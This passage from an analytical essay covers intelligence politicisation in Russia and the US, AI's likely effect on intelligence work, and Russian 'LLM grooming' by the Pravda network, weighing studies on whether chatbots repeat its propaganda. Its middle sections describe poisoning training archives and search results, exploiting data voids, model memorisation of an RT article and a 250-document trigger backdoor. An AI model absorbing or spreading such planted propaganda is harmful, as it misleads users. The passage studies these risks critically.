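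The resemblance to Russia is clearest in the incentives, since the Russian problem would begin with intelligence officers learning to keep quiet. Curlee (2026), a former CIA and White House official, writes in *What They Want to Hear* that officers are learning to do so from dismissals and revoked security clearances.

The 2026 war with Iran fits this pattern less well. Before the United States and Israel attacked, the CIA reportedly warned that hardliners might replace Iran's Supreme Leader if he were killed, and its director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly called the options for regime change "farcical". Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill, in RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* (2026), conclude that the agencies did their work but had little influence. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside Trump's American regime change* recounts that Trump's own senior advisers picked apart the Israeli case for war the day after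 Benjamin Netanyahu made it. Trump therefore went to war despite receiving an honest assessment and hearing the objections, whereas Dylan and his co-authors think Russian officers spoiled the assessment before it reached Putin.

Lomas and Savill also doubt that loyalty was the main problem. Fiona Hill, who once advised Trump on Russia, says he distrusts anyone who isn't personally loyal to him, but Lomas and Savill think he followed his instincts, as other leaders have done. If they are right, Dylan's "loyalty trap" explains the dismissals better than the decision to attack Iran. The dismissals could still bring the American system closer to the Russian one. When intelligence chiefs testified to Congress that March, they tried to reflect their agencies' assessments without directly contradicting the President.

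The administration says it is doing the opposite of what Dylan alleges. RUSI's *The War on American Intelligence* reports that Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard and FBI director Kash Patel say they are ridding the agencies of politicisation and abuse. Iraq showed that politicisation is a real problem, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence Community's Politicization* argues that the agencies had long kept policymakers' pressure within manageable limits by coordinating their views and separating clear data from uncertain probabilities.

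A fair test of the administration's claim is whether officials lose their jobs for being wrong or for giving unwelcome assessments. Vidaud lost his because France had misread Russia. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse led the US Defense Intelligence Agency when, in June 2025, a leak revealed its preliminary view that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by months, not years. The agency had limited confidence in that view, which may have been wrong. But Lomas and Savill think Kruse lost his job mainly because the assessment contradicted the President, which supports Dylan's account more than the administration's.

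## Artificial intelligence, open sources and Russian disinformation

In the autumn of 2025 Dylan published four articles about present-day technology and information, each with one co-author. Three came out within four weeks, according to the dates on his page at the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence. One is a forecast for the intelligence agencies. The other three are about how states compete over public information. One of these, on Russian propaganda and chatbots, relies on evidence that other researchers dispute.

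### Gradual change or revolution

In *Emerging technologies and national security intelligence*, Dylan and Stivang (2025) ask which new technologies will most affect intelligence work over the medium term. In the abstract, they choose artificial intelligence and quantum technologies. Quantum technologies exploit the odd behaviour of very small particles, and codebreakers are most interested in a quantum computer that could defeat widely used kinds of encryption. Dylan and Stivang expect both technologies to matter more as new devices produce more data throughout society. They think parts of these technologies have already disrupted core features of intelligence work, but they forecast gradual development, not an abrupt break.

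Two scholars who had written about the CIA with Dylan reached a similar view of the internet five years earlier. In *Intelligence in the Cyber Era*, Gioe, Goodman and Stevens (2020) complain that writers on intelligence often use the word "revolution" but rarely define it. They borrow three tests from the political scientist Lucas Kello, under which an intelligence revolution must rapidly change the nature and practice of the work, disrupt the whole system, and change which states are best at it. They conclude that the cyber era has brought a technological revolution but not an intelligence one, because the leading intelligence powers still lead and do much the same job with new tools.

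Their history of radio shows that how quickly a technology seems to change intelligence depends heavily on the starting date. Marconi brought his wireless to London in 1896, but when war broke out nearly twenty years later, the number of messages in the air still surprised the Admiralty and the War Office. Within a few months, naval intelligence had reorganised and was reading German signals with the help of captured codebooks. British codebreakers read several countries' messages between the wars, but by 1939 foreign governments had upgraded many of their codes. Such adaptation is one reason a technical leap seldom gives either side a lasting lead. It also makes the third test very hard to pass, and even radio, which changed intelligence enormously, might not pass it.

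In Dylan and Stivang's account, AI seems closer to a revolution than the internet was, since they accept that the disruption has begun and differ mainly about its speed. Others expect greater change. The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and the future of espionage* (2025), based on an interview with the former White House cyber adviser Anne Neuberger, calls AI a force reshaping the foundations of intelligence. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the CIA's journal, argues for a more agile replacement for the "intelligence cycle", the sequence of collecting, processing, analysing and distributing information that American agencies have followed for more than 80 years. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that AI and quantum technologies could together do things that neither can do alone.

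AI has advanced rapidly since Dylan and Stivang forecast gradual change, but their forecast was about the work of intelligence agencies and may well hold. An agency with a better codebreaking tool still has to choose targets, get legal authority, check what it has read and persuade a minister to take notice, and a faster tool does not by itself speed up those steps. Outsiders will struggle to check the forecast, since an agency that had changed abruptly would probably keep quiet.

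### "Revisionist future"

Dylan's other article on AI, written with Elena Grossfeld, is about what Russia might do to AI systems the public uses. "LLM grooming" means publishing material in bulk so that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, absorb or retrieve and repeat it. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, thinks the aim is both to spread particular falsehoods and to corrupt AI infrastructure more broadly.

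The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that the French agency Viginum exposed in February 2024. Crovitz reports in *AI Models Need to be Disinfected* that the network used 150 sites to publish 3.6 million articles that year, aimed at 49 countries. Riddle reports that the American Sunlight Project, which investigated the network in early 2025, found almost no genuine traffic and very little original content, and concluded that the sites exist mainly to feed propaganda to AI systems.

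Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers train models on enormous collections of web pages, so a claim that appears on thousands of pages may leave a trace in the model. Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question, then build an answer from the results. If few other people have written about the subject, most of those results may be propaganda. A company can block a bad website from its chatbot's searches, but it can remove harmful material from a trained model only by training it again at great expense, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

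In *Revisionist future* (2025), Dylan and Grossfeld are concerned not only with false news but also with "collective memory", a society's shared understanding of its past. The Kremlin treats this as a matter of national security and uses laws and the media to support approved versions of history, as Public Seminar's *Putin's Retrotopia* (2025) describes. One case is the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939, whose secret protocols divided eastern Europe between Hitler and Stalin. Moscow denied for decades that the protocols existed. The Soviet parliament condemned them in 1989, but Putin has since defended the pact. The Russian state can enforce its current version only at home, but a chatbot that repeated it in a neutral tone would spread it to people who would never open a Russian state website.

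The phrase "politics of eternity" comes from the historian Timothy Snyder's *The Road to Unfreedom* (2018). It describes a politics in which the nation is always the innocent victim of the same returning enemies, so its leaders offer protection from old threats instead of a better future. The Kremlin's portrayal of the war in Ukraine as another fight against Nazis fits this description closely, as does one of the network's fabricated stories, that President Zelensky spent 14.2 million euros of Western military aid on the Eagle's Nest, an estate that Hitler used to visit.

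In a passage that Crovitz quotes, Dylan and Grossfeld write that people who consult language models are "increasingly receiving subtly contaminated responses". Support for this claim depends on three studies with rather different designs.

### Does grooming work?

Dylan and Grossfeld draw on a test by NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false narratives from the Pravda network, repeated the false claims about a third of the time on average. Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, notes that Dylan and Grossfeld took the result from a trade-journal article about the test, then presents their paper as a sobering academic analysis of the danger. Because the paper relies on NewsGuard's test, a reader who comes across both might mistake them for independent findings.

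NewsGuard's result shows that chatbots sometimes repeated these claims when asked about them, but not how the claims got into the answers or how often an ordinary user would encounter one. A single round of testing also can't establish a trend, so this evidence doesn't support the word "increasingly".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different figure. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They did this from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city because answers vary between attempts. They coded the 416 responses by hand. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini.

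They also counted links to Pravda sites, which appeared in 34 responses (8%), nearly all from Copilot. Only four of these used the links to support a false claim. Most of the rest included some kind of warning, but about a third of them presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda outlet more credit than it deserves.

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Fourteen of the links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's own very specific questions, and the other 20 in answers to questions the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get round safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated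 a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also warn against overstating the role of hostile actors, partly because Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets.

Grooming and data voids aren't really rival explanations, however. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions. But a competent propagandist would concentrate on subjects that nobody else covers, and anyone who invents an obscure event is at first the only source on it. They concede that people may create voids deliberately. Their study is good evidence that these four chatbots rarely endorsed the network's claims in the spring of 2025, at least in English. With 13 questions it can't settle much more, and it can't separate what a model had learned in training from what it had just looked up.

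In April 2026 DFRLab published an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site, and a year later it held about 40,000. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion items in each monthly release, but it could be a large share of the material on a subject that few others write about.

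Developers filter such archives before they use them, so DFRLab next looked for the propaganda in a finished model. It chose Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta whose training data stopped in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. The researchers therefore tested it instead with a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. When the researchers typed in its opening, the model completed the rest almost word for word. They could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

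A model can therefore memorise Russian propaganda but also avoid much of it. A model that can complete an article from its first line will not necessarily present its contents as fact to someone who asks about the laboratories, and the audit could not test whether any model had learned from Pravda. DFRLab's claims about the archive are well supported, but its argument is weaker when it cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. Those documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing a model's account of a war.

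Despite their opposite headlines, both studies found Russian material about biological laboratories in AI output, and both point to the shortage of other reporting on the subject. They differ more on the remedy. Alyukov and colleagues want better journalism to fill the gaps, while DFRLab wants developers to clean the archives before training.

Commentators also disagree about how long any damage would last. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), commenting on the Russian grooming story, saw no good reason for panic, partly because the effects of grooming may disappear as companies update their models and improve their safeguards. DFRLab worries that material is permanent once a model has been trained on it. This matters less if companies soon replace the model, but they may train its successor on a web that contains more Pravda articles.

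The network's operators do have one advantage over the British planners who tried to deceive Moscow in the Cold War, because they can ask a chatbot a question and see whether it repeats their story. It is harder for them to tell whether anyone believes it. None of the three tests covers the last part of Dylan and Grossfeld's argument, the step from a chatbot's answer to what a society remembers, and most of the claims that Crovitz lists are about current events rather than history.

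### Trolling and open-source investigators

Dylan co-wrote his other two articles of that autumn with Thomas Colley, who studies war and propaganda. In *International lulz* (2025), they look for the strategic logic behind trolling in diplomacy, the mocking and provocative messages that governments aim at one another. "Lulz" is internet slang for laughs at somebody else's expense.

*The War on Open-Source Intelligence* (2025), in the *Washington Quarterly*, is about the conflict over a practice that the JIB had quietly relied on in the 1940s. In 2022 Dylan had written admiringly of investigators who could follow an army from a laptop. A government that lies about its army has an obvious reason to want to stop them. According to Coulthart in *Open source volunteer research networks*, Russia has launched cyberattacks on members of Bellingcat, and volunteers, because they work outside government,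 lack the counterintelligence protection that officials normally get.

Attackers can also use methods other than hacking. Alyukov and colleagues mention Operation Overload, a campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories. This takes few resources, and it works even if the analysts debunk every story correctly, because they have less time for other work. It may also make grooming chatbots easier. Investigators and reporters publish much of the reliable material on obscure military subjects. If they stop, a chatbot that searches for information about an alleged laboratory or a massacre will find fewer reliable pages alongside the Russian ones.
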